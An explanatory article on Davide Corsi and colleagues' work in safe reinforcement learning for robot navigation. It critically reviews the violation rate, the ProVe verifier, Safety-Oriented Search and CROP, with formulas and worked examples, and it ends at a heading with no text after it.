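# Davide Corsi on training safe reinforcement-learning agents with task-level properties

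## What problem does Corsi work on, and how is a policy's safety measured?

Davide Corsi is a computer scientist who works on the safety of robots controlled by neural networks. The networks learn to control the robots through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A robot can do well in thousands of test runs and still drive into a wall when its network receives an input that nobody tried. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a talk at the University of California, Irvine, Corsi (2025) gave autonomous surgery and navigation as examples of tasks where safety is critical.

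Corsi did his PhD at the University of Verona, where he worked under Alessandro Farinelli from 2019 to 2023. His *Resume* also lists several months in 2022 at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem with Guy Katz, whose group builds tools for proving facts about neural networks. In January 2024 he joined Roy Fox's lab at Irvine as a postdoctoral researcher, and he has since begun working on robots that run on foundation models.

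One idea from the Verona years is to check a controller against written rules, such as "obstacle close in front, do not go forward", while it is still learning, and to use the result to guide the learning. Three papers develop it. *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2022), on which Enrico Marchesini and Corsi share first authorship, used the rules to choose among mutated copies of a controller. Corsi's collaborators wrote the other two without him. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) subtracted rule violations from the reward, and *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) generated the rules from the agent's own unsafe moves. Both build on the violation rate, a measure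 of safety that Corsi helped to define.

### Reward and cost

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. The policy is the neural network that maps each observation to an action, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over a run.

Most of the examples here come from mapless navigation, in which a robot must reach a target using only local distance readings and the target's relative position. In the version that Marchesini and colleagues set up in 2023, the robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target. On every other step, its reward is how much closer it moved to the target, minus a small time penalty, with no term for obstacles.

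An engineer can subtract points for collisions, but then has to decide how many. Corsi (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis, cites experiments in which agents ignored a penalty that was too small and did the task badly when it was too large. The alternative is a separate signal, the cost, which is positive when the agent does something unsafe. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises reward while trying to keep the accumulated cost under a fixed limit:

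$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le h$$

Here π is the policy and h is the limit. The expected return is

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The expected cost J_C has the same form with the cost in place of the reward.

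A limit is easier to set than a penalty weight because its meaning is clear. If the cost is 1 on every unsafe step and 0 on the rest, the undiscounted total divided by the number of steps is the share of steps that were unsafe. But a policy that occasionally collides still satisfies the constraint as long as the average cost stays under the limit h.

In practice, the agent usually receives a cost only when it collides, since nobody has a good formula for how risky the other states are. If the robot drives forward from a spot very close to a wall and hits it, the agent receives a cost for that one action in that one state. The cost carries no direct information about driving forward from slightly closer, or from the same spot with the target somewhere else, although both moves are just as bad.

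Marchesini and colleagues concluded that the agent has to visit many unsafe states to learn to avoid them. Neural networks generalise from one input to similar ones, so the agent can learn something from a single collision, but they object to how many collisions it needs.

### Properties and the violation rate

Someone who knows the robot's size and top speed already knows where driving forward is a mistake, and can write it down. A task-level property consists of an input region and a forbidden action: for every input in the region, the policy must not choose that action. The robot in the 2023 navigation experiments has 11 distance readings, x₀ to x₁₀, on a scale from 0 to 1, and two inputs, x₁₁ and x₁₂, for the target's distance and heading. The rule "obstacle close in front, do not go forward" becomes

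$$x_5 \in [0,\, 0.05],\quad \text{other readings} \in [0,\, 1],\quad x_{11}, x_{12} \in [-1,\, 1] \;\Rightarrow\; a \ne 4$$

where x₅ is the reading straight ahead and action 4 is the forward movement. Only x₅ has a narrow range. The rest may take any value, so the rule covers every arrangement of obstacles to the sides and every position of the target. The figure of 0.05 comes from a measurement: the robot needs at least that much room to turn away at full speed.

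The same English sentence can produce quite a different region. Marzari and colleagues' version, for a robot with five distance readings, applies only when the two outermost readings are between 0.95 and 1 and the two next to the centre are between 0.03 and 0.08. A policy's result on one region does not carry over to the other.

The policies in question give each action a score and take the action with the highest one. A policy therefore breaks the rule at any input where "forward" outscores everything else, and the violation rate is the share of the region where this happens:

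$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{volume of the part of the region where the policy picks the forbidden action}}{\text{volume of the whole region}}$$

At 0% the property holds throughout. With several properties, the usual practice is to average their rates.

Measuring the share of situations in which a policy obeys the rules is more useful than a verifier's yes or no. Rules this broad cover a vast range of situations, and hardly any trained policy obeys them in every one. A verifier would therefore fail nearly all policies and give no help in choosing between them. The reward doesn't help much with that choice either.

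Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, tracked a navigation robot through training and found that it followed the rules less well after many successful epochs. It had started to take shorter paths, closer to the obstacles. They also found very few violations at the start of training, when the robot had learned nothing and mostly stayed near its starting point, so a low violation rate doesn't show that a policy is competent.

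### How ProVe computes the rate

*Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, UAI 2021) presents a tool called ProVe ("Property Verifier"). It performs formal verification, a computation that covers every input in a region rather than only sampled ones.

ProVe treats the region as a box, with one interval per input, and passes it through the network layer by layer. At each node, it calculates the lowest and highest values the node could take, given the ranges of the nodes before it. For the lowest value, it uses the low end of each range with a positive weight and the high end of each range with a negative weight. It uses the opposite ends for the highest value. At the output, this gives a lower and an upper bound on each action's score.

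For the rule about going forward, the comparison can end in three ways:

- If the lower bound for "forward" is above the upper bounds of all other actions, the policy goes forward everywhere in the box, and the whole box counts as a violation.
- If some other action's lower bound is above the upper bound for "forward", the policy never goes forward there, and the box is safe.
- If the ranges overlap so that neither holds, ProVe cuts the box in two and tries again on each half.

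The violation rate is the total volume of the violating boxes divided by the volume of the region.

A case with one input shows the arithmetic. Let a distance reading x lie between 0 and 0.05, let "forward" always score 0.03, and let "turn" score x. The policy goes forward whenever x is below 0.03, so the true violation rate is 0.03/0.05, or 60%. On the whole region "turn" scores anything from 0 to 0.05, which overlaps with 0.03, and there is no verdict. Halving the box settles the lower half, and halving the undecided upper half gives this:

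| Range of x (and of the score for "turn") | Verdict | Share of region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.025 | "forward" always wins: violation | 50% |
| 0.025 to 0.0375 | undecided | 25% |
| 0.0375 to 0.05 | "turn" always wins: safe | 25% |

The rate is therefore between 50% and 75%, and it is 75% only if the whole undecided piece is bad. Two more cuts narrow the range to between 56.25% and 62.5%.

The bounds in this example are exact, but the check on the whole box is still inconclusive because the two ranges do not show which score is higher at the same x. In real networks, the bounds are also loose because interval arithmetic treats quantities as independent even when they depend on the same input. For x − x, with x between 0 and 0.05, it returns a range from −0.05 to 0.05 instead of 0. Smaller boxes reduce this error too.

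The cutting could go on forever at the crossing point, so ProVe stops at a smallest step. For the navigation robot, Corsi and colleagues set that step to the precision of the distance sensor. The example here has one input, a single crossing point, and only one undecided box at a time. With a dozen inputs, the crossing is a surface that can run through many boxes, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the depth of the cutting. The order of the cuts also matters. In a small test with two inputs, Corsi found that splitting the widest input first used over 90% less memory than the worst case would need after 21 rounds.

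The 2020 method, ProVe's predecessor, also divided the region into boxes, but it estimated the output bounds by running the network on a few sample points in each box and taking the lowest and highest scores. Formal bounds tend to be too wide and sampled bounds too narrow, sometimes by very different amounts. On one large box where the output really spans about 0.0091, Corsi and colleagues got a span of 11 from Neurify, an existing formal tool, and a much closer 0.0063 from 20 samples. But sampling can miss a violation between the sample points, so a violation rate of zero doesn't prove the policy is safe, which is why they called the method semi-formal.

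### Why exact verification does not fit inside training

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, so verification should be expected to be slow in the worst case. The difficulty comes from the network's ReLUs, units that either pass their input on or output zero. If we fix which of the two each ReLU does, the network is linear and the property is easy to check, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ possible combinations.

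That result concerns the yes-or-no question, whether any violation exists. The violation rate asks how many there are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, gave an exact procedure for inputs with a finite number of decimal places. It asks a standard verifier whether a box contains a violation, then whether it contains a safe point, and halves the box if both answers are yes. They also proved that this counting problem is #P-complete. (#P is the class of problems that ask for the number of solutions, and they expected the count to be harder than finding one.)

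For the small networks that steer these robots, measured verification times are more informative than worst-case theorems. ProVe is fast for a verifier. It took about 19 minutes in total to check 15 standard properties of an aircraft system, while Neurify took about seven hours. On navigation policies, Marchesini and colleagues measured an average of about 2 minutes 37 seconds per check. That is fast enough for a check before deployment, but during training every update changes the weights, so the old result no longer applies. Ten thousand checks at that speed would take 18 days.

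In 2021, Corsi and colleagues hoped that running the boxes in parallel on a graphics processor would let them compute output bounds during training. A year later, Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli judged existing tools still too slow for that, and all three central papers instead estimate violations from sampled inputs.

### A share of inputs is not a frequency of failures

The violation rate gives every point in the region equal weight, but a working robot receives some inputs constantly and others never, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean the robot fails six times out of ten. The one-input policy never breaks the rule if the readings that actually occur in the region are all above 0.03, and breaks it every time if they are all below. The robot may also rarely enter the region.

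When Corsi and colleagues introduced the measure in 2020, they warned that the rates "do not measure the true probability of a property violation" in normal operation, because inputs are not equally likely. They added that the rate is usually an upper or a lower bound on that probability. In their ProVe paper the next year, they called it an upper bound without qualification. The one-input policy shows that this claim is too strong.

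Corsi and colleagues' evidence was a plot for CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart. The violations lay at inputs that the policy rarely met over 10,000 episodes, so the rate overstated the danger in that case. The rate equals a probability only under Marzari and colleagues' condition that the inputs are drawn uniformly from the region.

The ProVe paper also has the best available comparison of violation rates and collision rates. It uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and two rules: never turn left if an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right if one is close on the right. Corsi and colleagues picked six policies with equal reward and violation rates of roughly 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5%. The policies' estimated collision rates, in the same order, were 14.21, 9.34, 8.22, 5.04, 3.71 and 0.72%.

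Ranking the policies by violation rate gives the same order as ranking them by collision rate, which is good support for using the violation rate to choose between policies. But the violation rate ranges from 2.7 to about 7 times the collision rate, so no fixed factor converts one into the other. The collision rates also come from a dataset of dangerous encounters, so they are not frequencies in ordinary flight. Another network satisfied all 15 of the standard ACAS properties and still had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%, so the properties did not cover everything that could go wrong.

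## How can a safety check guide an agent that is still learning?

A violation rate estimated from samples takes little time to compute, so a program can use it to choose between versions of a policy during training. In a 2022 paper, Marchesini and colleagues introduced a method that does this, called Safety-Oriented Search (SOS). At regular intervals, SOS makes altered copies of the policy, tests them, and continues training from one that looks safer and no worse at the task. They proposed SOS as an alternative to constrained reinforcement learning, which they argued often fails to keep agents within its cost limits and restricts exploration, so that agents settle for poor ways of doing the task.

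### The case against constrained training

The main evidence for both complaints had come from Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The three, all at OpenAI, built Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. They set a limit of 25 unsafe steps for an episode of 1,000 steps.

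They compared constrained methods with PPO, a standard training algorithm that ignores the cost. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) works out at each update how to improve the policy without breaking the limit. Lagrangian PPO puts a weight λ on the cost and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - h\big)$$

λ rises while the cost is above the limit h, which increases the penalty for unsafe steps, and falls once the cost is below h.

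On six tasks that Ray and colleagues recommend for researchers with little computing power, CPO earned about as much reward as PPO, but its overshoot of the cost limit was still 57% of PPO's. Lagrangian PPO cut the overshoot to about 6% of PPO's, but it earned only 38% of PPO's reward.

The low reward is also weak evidence about exploration. PPO earns part of its reward by taking unsafe actions, and a policy that respects the limit can't earn that part. But the same Lagrangian technique applied to another algorithm, TRPO, earned 56.5% of PPO's reward and exceeded the limit by even less, so the constraint alone doesn't explain the shortfall. Marchesini and colleagues have a better argument from their own runs, where Lagrangian PPO often learned to avoid collisions by standing still or driving in circles, which kept it within the limit but abandoned the task.

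Based on their results, Ray and colleagues instead recommended constrained reinforcement learning as the standard approach to safe exploration and asked for better algorithms. Corsi also adopted constrained training in the thesis he finished in 2023.

### One round of the search

SOS leaves the ordinary training alone. PPO, or a similar algorithm, keeps raising the reward without looking at the cost, and the search runs alongside it. With the settings in *Enhancing Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marchesini's doctoral thesis (2022), it works like this:

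1. Whenever the agent incurs a cost, SOS stores the state in a buffer.
2. When a search is due, SOS draws 250 of these unsafe states and measures how strongly each weight in the network affects the outputs there.
3. It makes ten copies of the policy and adds random noise to their weights, with less noise on the weights that have a strong effect. It also keeps one unaltered copy.
4. It runs all eleven policies for 15 episodes each and records their average reward and cost.
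5. It discards every altered copy that earned less reward or incurred more cost than the unaltered one.
6. Among the policies that remain, it picks the one with the lowest estimated violation rate, and training continues from there.

Suppose the current agent earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 50. A copy with a reward of 21 and a cost of 45 remains a candidate, but one with a reward of 19 and a cost of 5 is rejected, although it is far safer. SOS accepts safety improvements only if they don't reduce the reward, and it has no equivalent of the limit h, which would let an engineer require a particular level of safety.

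One round takes 165 test episodes, mostly with untested policies. On a real robot, some of those tests would end in collisions. Marchesini and colleagues therefore assume access to a simulator, as most deep reinforcement learning researchers do.

### Which weights the mutation changes

Adding the same amount of noise to every weight tends to wreck a network because some weights affect its outputs far more than others. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, dealt with this by dividing the noise on each weight by the weight's sensitivity, which is how much the outputs change when the weight changes. They wanted copies that would respond much like the original on a sample of inputs it had met. SOS uses nearly the same formula, but takes the sample from the stored unsafe states:

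$$\omega_w = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j \in Y}\ \frac{1}{|b|}\sum_{s \in b}\left|\frac{\partial f_j(s)}{\partial w}\right| \qquad\qquad \delta_w = \frac{G_w}{\max(\omega_w,\ \omega')}$$

Here b is the batch of unsafe states, Y is the set of outputs, f_j(s) is output j in state s, and ω_w is the sensitivity of weight w. G_w is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and δ_w is the change SOS makes to the weight. The floor ω′, set at 0.01, stops the noise from growing without limit when a weight has almost no effect.

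Three values of the sensitivity show what the division does:

| Sensitivity in unsafe states | Standard deviation of the noise | Approximate effect on an output there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 (below the floor) | 10 | 0.01 |

The mutation adds the least noise to the weights that most affect behaviour in unsafe states, and the most to weights that hardly matter there but may matter a lot elsewhere. The formula therefore protects the policy's behaviour in unsafe states more than its behaviour elsewhere. Yet Marchesini and colleagues describe the mutation as a way to make the policy explore different actions near unsafe states. Their remark that averaging over the unsafe states reduces the overall change to the policy fits the formula better.

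The protection is partial because every weight still moves. A policy with 60 inputs and two layers of 64 units has about 8,000 weights, so many small changes can add up to a different action. The sensitivities are also absolute values, so they don't show which direction is safer. A mutation may turn the robot towards a hazard or away from it, and the two can be distinguished only through the test episodes and the selection.

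Marchesini and colleagues plotted the actions that a policy chose over several epochs, with and without the mutation. The mutated policy's actions were distributed much like the original's, while plain Gaussian noise produced a very different distribution. This supports the claim that the mutation is gentle. But the plots pool all the states the robot passed through, so they don't show whether the mutation led to new actions in the unsafe states.

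An ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what it contributes, gives better support for using unsafe states. On a task called PointGoal1, Marchesini and colleagues tried SOS with plain Gaussian noise, and then with sensitivities computed on arbitrary states. Both versions ended with lower returns and higher costs than ordinary PPO. Using unsafe states clearly helped, but possibly not for the reason they give. Copies that behave as before near a hazard but differently elsewhere might find routes that stay further from hazards. Testing a version with extra noise on the sensitive weights would have helped compare the two explanations, but the 2022 paper doesn't include one.

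The same ablation also casts doubt on their claim that SOS can at worst match the algorithm it runs on because it can always keep the current agent. If the selection had rejected every inferior copy, bad mutations would have left PPO's performance roughly intact. Safety Gym rearranges the hazards at the start of each episode, so a worse copy can pass a 15-episode test by luck, and testing ten copies makes this more likely. The test episodes also use up part of the training budget.

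### Estimating the violation rate

The cost is a coarse way to compare the remaining copies because it registers only unsafe events that actually happened. SOS compares them on three hand-written properties instead:

- If hazards are too close in front, the robot must turn in either direction or move backward.
- If hazards are too close on the right and in front, it must turn left or move backward.
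- If hazards are too close on the left and in front, it must turn right or move backward.

For the simplest robot, Marchesini's encoding of the rule about hazards in front applies when four hazard readings lie between 0.7 and 1. The steering output must then be below −0.2 or above 0.2, or the drive output must be negative. A robot that simply stops in front of a hazard breaks this rule, even if it never incurs a cost. The properties can therefore penalise some of the idle behaviour that Lagrangian PPO learned.

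Since ProVe was too slow for this, Marchesini and colleagues used sampled output ranges, much like those in Corsi's semi-formal method of 2020. They call this Estimated Verification. If X′ is a sample from the property's input region, the estimated range of output j is

$$\left[\ \min_{x \in X'} f_j(x),\ \ \max_{x \in X'} f_j(x)\ \right]$$

The verifier then compares these ranges as if they were real bounds. In the main experiments, the sample consisted of stored unsafe states that fell inside the region. This took about half as long as sampling from the whole region and performed about as well, but it makes the estimate depend on which states the agent has already visited.

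As with the 2020 method, the samples can miss violations. If a policy breaks a rule in 1% of the region, 60 points drawn uniformly at random will miss every violation about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55).

A complete grid would solve this in principle, since a real sensor can distinguish only a limited number of values. Marchesini and colleagues point out that their estimate becomes exact if the sample includes every distinguishable input. But for a robot with 11 distance readings, a grid with just 20 values per reading has 20¹¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, points. Checking one policy would take about 57 hours at a billion points per second.

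The estimates were nonetheless close to the formal results, with an error below 0.5% for 60 samples, and each check was more than 73.8 times faster than formal verification. Training with SOS on PointGoal1 took a couple of hours, and the researchers estimated that it would take more than 48 hours with formal checks. (The paper names Neurify as the formal tool, but Marchesini's thesis gives the same figures for ProVe.) An error of that size matters little when SOS ranks copies, unless their rates are almost equal.

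The three rules covered 98.7% of the unsafe states that the agents visited, a high figure for so few rules. A rule nearly always applied where something went wrong, but obeying it might not have prevented the problem.

Rules are also harder to write for more complicated robots. For a wheeled robot, "turn left" is a simple condition on one or two outputs. Doggo, Safety Gym's four-legged robot, has 12 joints and must coordinate its legs to turn left. Marchesini and colleagues wrote no properties for Doggo because they would have needed to know its kinematics, so SOS simply picked the copy with the lowest cost. They suggest that more compact descriptions of the robot's state might get around this problem.

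### Results in Safety Gym

The experiments used the six tasks that Ray and colleagues recommend. Four use the simple Point robot, one uses a wheeled car and one uses Doggo. Marchesini and colleagues ran every method with ten random seeds, where Ray and colleagues had used three, and compared SOS, running on PPO, with plain PPO, CPO, Lagrangian PPO and IPO, which adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective to keep the cost within its limit.

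On the five tasks with properties, SOS earned returns close to PPO's and ended with costs close to Lagrangian PPO's. CPO and IPO earned good returns but exceeded the cost limit. On Doggo, SOS matched CPO's return at a much lower cost, while Lagrangian PPO stayed within the limit but failed to learn to walk. SOS took only about 4% longer to train than PPO because the copies can run in parallel. The results include the extra test episodes.

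The match with Lagrangian PPO's cost is less impressive than it sounds, because Marchesini and colleagues set the limit for the constrained methods to the cost that SOS had reached by the end of training. Lagrangian PPO was therefore bound to end up near that cost if it worked properly. Setting the limit this way is reasonable for comparing returns at equal cost, and SOS did very well in that comparison. But the experiment doesn't show whether SOS could reach the lower costs that constrained training might achieve with a stricter limit.

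Tuning may also have given SOS a small advantage. Marchesini chose its settings after trying different seeds on Safety Gym's Goal tasks, and four of the six test tasks are Goal tasks. The team used existing implementations of the constrained baselines except IPO, which it had to write and tune itself because IPO's authors had released no code.

The pattern held beyond PPO and Safety Gym. With TD3, a different training algorithm, SOS kept the reward similar and lowered the cost on two Point tasks. In a mapless navigation task with a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, it again gave a better combination of reward and cost than the baselines. In *Safety-Informed Mutations for Evolutionary Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marchesini and Amato (2022) later tested mutations based on unsafe states on a locomotion task with 12 degrees of freedom and on a navigation task, and also found safer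 policies with returns comparable to the original algorithm's.

### How much the written rules add

In a further ablation on PointGoal1, Marchesini and colleagues removed Estimated Verification and had SOS pick the copy with the lowest cost, as on Doggo. This version still outperformed the baselines, but SOS with the property check earned more reward at a lower cost, and the improvement appeared early in training. The properties therefore helped, but much of the advantage over constrained training came from the mutations and the test episodes.

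The rules affect the agent only when SOS chooses between copies. Between searches, PPO trains on the reward alone and can drift back towards unsafe shortcuts. SOS can correct this only if one of ten random copies is better. In 2023, Marchesini and colleagues instead subtracted the violation rate from the reward, so that the rules also affect ordinary training.

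## What happens when property violations are subtracted from the reward?

Subtracting the violation rate from the reward removes the need for mutated copies. The method combines the violation rate, which Corsi and colleagues computed with ProVe, with the sampling shortcut from SOS. Marchesini and Farinelli had developed both with Corsi. Marchesini and colleagues relied mainly on hand-written rules. Marzari and colleagues then replaced these with rules that a program builds from the agent's own collisions, a method they named CROP (Collection and Refinement of Online Properties).

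### How the penalty works

In Marchesini and colleagues' version, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) - Z_\pi(s_t \pm \epsilon)\right]$$

where Z_π is the policy's violation rate in an area around the current state, and ε sets the size of that area. For comparison, they also trained agents with a cost penalty, which takes off a fixed amount for each collision.

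A short sampling procedure estimates Z_π:

1. Find every property whose input region contains the current state.
2. Draw m random inputs from each of those regions and run them through the policy.
3. Count the inputs at which the policy picks the forbidden action.
4. Divide the count by the total number of inputs drawn.

In step 3, the program subtracts the forbidden action's score from every action's score. If three actions score 3, 1 and 2, and the first is forbidden, the differences are 0, −2 and −1. The forbidden action's own difference is always 0, so if no other difference is above 0, the policy picks the forbidden action and the input counts as a violation.

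If the robot has obstacles close in front and on the left, two rules apply. If the program draws 100 inputs for each rule, and the policy wrongly goes forward on 40 of the first 100 and wrongly turns left on 10 of the second 100, the penalty is 50/200, or 0.25.

Sampling takes no extra driving, and Marchesini and colleagues expected it to reduce the number of unsafe states the agent has to visit. The training algorithm treats the penalty as part of the reward for the step the agent actually took, so it doesn't correct each sampled decision individually. The advantage over a fixed penalty is that the penalty for an unsafe step is larger if the policy would also choose the forbidden action in most similar situations.

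The hand-written rules had large gaps. On average, fewer than one applied when the agent did something unsafe. Marchesini and colleagues therefore had the program add a rule after each unsafe move, forbidding the same action in a fixed-size area around the state where it happened.

### Accuracy of the sampled rate

To test the estimate, Marchesini and colleagues took ten policies from random points in training and checked them against three rules, which forbid moving forward, turning left or turning right towards a close obstacle. ProVe gave an average violation rate of 76.53% in about 2 minutes 37 seconds. Estimating the rate from 100 samples per rule gave 76.00% in 0.053 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was 76.17% and took 0.060 seconds.

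Errors in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, so the method looks more precise than a single check is. At a true rate of 76%, one estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. That is probably precise enough for a penalty that training applies many thousands of times.

Samples can miss rare violations, so they are less useful for showing that a policy is safe. If m independent samples contain no violation, the true violation rate p could still be as high as about 3/m at 95% confidence (from solving (1 − p)^m = 0.05). This upper bound is about 3% for 100 samples and 0.03% for 10,000.

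### Tests with a simulated TurtleBot3

Marchesini and colleagues trained their policies on a simulated TurtleBot3 in a 4-by-4-metre arena. In the hardest versions, the robot could detect the obstacles but also drive through them. Each pass through an obstacle counted as a collision, but the episode continued, so an agent could earn more reward by taking an unsafe shortcut. They ran training ten times for each method and set the cost limit for Lagrangian PPO to the average cost of the agent with the cost penalty.

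They then used ProVe to check the trained policies. With moving obstacles, the violation rates, written as fractions, were:

| Forbidden move | Violation penalty | Lagrangian PPO | Cost penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.22 ± 0.15 | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 0.32 ± 0.23 |
| Left | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 0.11 ± 0.08 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| Right | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.18 ± 0.16 | 0.08 ± 0.08 |
| Sum | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

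The violation penalty had the lowest sum, but the spreads between runs were often as large as the gaps between methods. Lagrangian PPO did much better on the rule about going forward, but it also failed to learn to navigate in this environment, and a robot that seldom drives forward will seldom break that rule. With fixed obstacles, the sums were 1.11 for the violation penalty and 1.21 for both alternatives, so even the best method broke the rules in 37% of their regions on average.

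The results in a new arena are more convincing. It measured 6 by 6 metres and mixed fixed and moving obstacles of different shapes. Marchesini and colleagues tested the best policy from each run there:

| Method | Targets reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 |
| Violation penalty | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 |
| Cost penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 |

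The agent with the violation penalty reached three times as many targets as Lagrangian PPO at about the same cost. It also had the lowest cost per target, at 2.3, compared with 4.0 for the cost penalty, 5.2 for plain PPO and 7.3 for Lagrangian PPO.

The size of the penalty might explain part of this. Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, used a cost penalty of 1 per unsafe interaction, while a violation rate cannot exceed 1. If the 2023 experiments used the same value, agents with the violation penalty lost less reward per collision, which could have led them to take more risks and reach more targets. A smaller penalty wouldn't explain why they also collided less, and according to Marzari, smaller fixed penalties had led to more unsafe behaviour in the earlier experiments.

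In one test, rules that covered every possible target position worked better than rules with the same narrow width for every input, but even the narrow rules beat the cost penalty. In a simulated drone task, where writing rules by hand was too difficult, Marchesini and colleagues used only the automatically generated rule. It still gave a better combination of reward and cost than the cost penalty or Lagrangian PPO.

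### How CROP builds a rule from a collision

CROP creates properties from the robot's unsafe moves, without hand-written rules. When the robot makes an unsafe move, CROP takes the observation from just before it and the action the robot chose. It turns each input x_i in that observation into an interval from x_i − ε to x_i, where ε is a small number. The new property forbids that action whenever every input falls within its interval.

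The intervals extend only downwards, so for distance readings the box covers obstacles slightly closer than the ones the robot met, where the same move should be at least as dangerous. That reasoning doesn't apply to the target's distance and heading, which get the same narrow intervals. Marchesini and colleagues' test suggests that wider ranges for the target would have worked better.

Many collisions are nearly the same, so CROP merges similar rules about the same action. Two rules count as different if both of these conditions hold for at least one input:

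- At least one of the two intervals lies within a danger range, such as 0 to 0.09.
- The gap between the intervals is larger than a threshold β, which Marzari and colleagues set to 0.1.

For example, one rule might have a left-hand reading between 0.95 and 1, meaning open space, and another between 0.04 and 0.09, meaning an obstacle. The second interval is in the danger range and the gap between the two is 0.86, so CROP keeps the rules separate. If both readings are outside the danger range, CROP ignores the difference between them, however large.

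To merge two rules, CROP takes the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit for each input. Here is a case with just two inputs and ε = 0.02:

| Rule against going forward | Front reading | Left reading |
|---|---|---|
| After one collision | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| After another collision | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.47 to 0.49 |
| Merged | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.47 to 0.50 |

The merged box contains the point with a front reading of 0.035 and a left reading of 0.495, which was in neither of the original boxes. Such points make up 22% of its area. The robot has never been seen to do anything unsafe there. (Even an original box contains only one state in which the robot actually made an unsafe move.)

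The share of new states grows quickly with the number of inputs, and the robot in the CROP experiments has 23. If two boxes differ by half their width in every input, as they do here, the originals fill less than 0.02% of the merged box, so nearly every sample comes from outside them. Those samples are still very close to real collisions, so going forward is probably a mistake there too. That assumption is riskier when the merged box is wide. In an example of merging from Marzari and colleagues, one side reading runs from 0.25 to 0.7.

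CROP deletes all its rules at the start of each episode because the list would otherwise keep growing. The penalty therefore depends only on unsafe moves from the current episode, and training doesn't produce a lasting set of rules that an engineer could inspect.

CROP also computes the penalty only after an unsafe move, so the agent still has to collide to learn. In later experiments with fixed obstacles, Marzari found that CROP reduced cost more slowly than the other methods but ended up with better results. Marzari's explanation was that the agent first had to experience many kinds of unsafe behaviour.

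### CROP against hand-written rules

Marzari and colleagues again used a simulated TurtleBot3, now with 21 distance readings covering all directions. They trained each method ten times and checked the final policies with formal verification against five hand-written rules. The summed violation rates were:

| Obstacles | CROP | Hand-written rules | Lagrangian PPO | Cost penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
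| Moving | 1.66 | 1.83 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| Fixed | 1.74 | 1.89 | 2.22 | 2.58 |

They label these figures as percentages, but the numbers appear to be fractions. If so, a sum of 1.66 over five rules is an average violation rate of 33%, and the policies still broke the rules in a large part of the input regions.

CROP had the lowest sum in both environments even though its agents had trained on different rules. It did worse than the hand-written rules on turning left and turning right in both environments, and better on the other three. Most of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. With moving obstacles, for instance, the rates for turning left were 0.43 ± 0.08 for CROP and 0.39 ± 0.1 for the hand-written rules.

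The gap looks far larger in an arena that the agents had not seen in training. The average cost was 1.8 for CROP, 2.1 for Lagrangian PPO, 2.4 for the cost penalty and 84.9 for the hand-written rules. Lagrangian PPO reached 4.0 targets, while the others reached between 8.2 and 8.8.

The figure of 84.9 probably doesn't show how hand-written rules perform in general. In Marchesini and colleagues' new arena, a penalty based mainly on such rules led to a lower cost than the cost penalty did, but here the cost was 35 times higher than with the cost penalty. One disastrous run can't explain the result, because the spread was only 28.6. Marzari and colleagues don't discuss it, and Marzari's thesis repeats the table's other three rows but omits this one. The comparison with the cost penalty is a better guide to CROP's value, and CROP's advantage there is small, with a cost of 1.8 ± 0.9 against 2.4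 ± 0.5.

Marzari and colleagues also report that CROP led to "fewer collisions" during training, but they calculated these figures from violation rates rather than by counting crashes. With fixed obstacles, CROP's sampled violation rate was 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the hand-written rules. They multiplied this difference by 200,000 sampled inputs and reported 180 fewer collisions. In the same way, they converted the 5.87-point difference between CROP and the cost penalty into 11,740 fewer collisions. Each of these "collisions" is an input at which the network would have chosen a forbidden action, whether or not the robot ever encountered that situation or hit anything. Marchesini and colleagues had done a similar calculation but more accurately called the results "unsafe policy decisions".

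### A guarantee for the estimate

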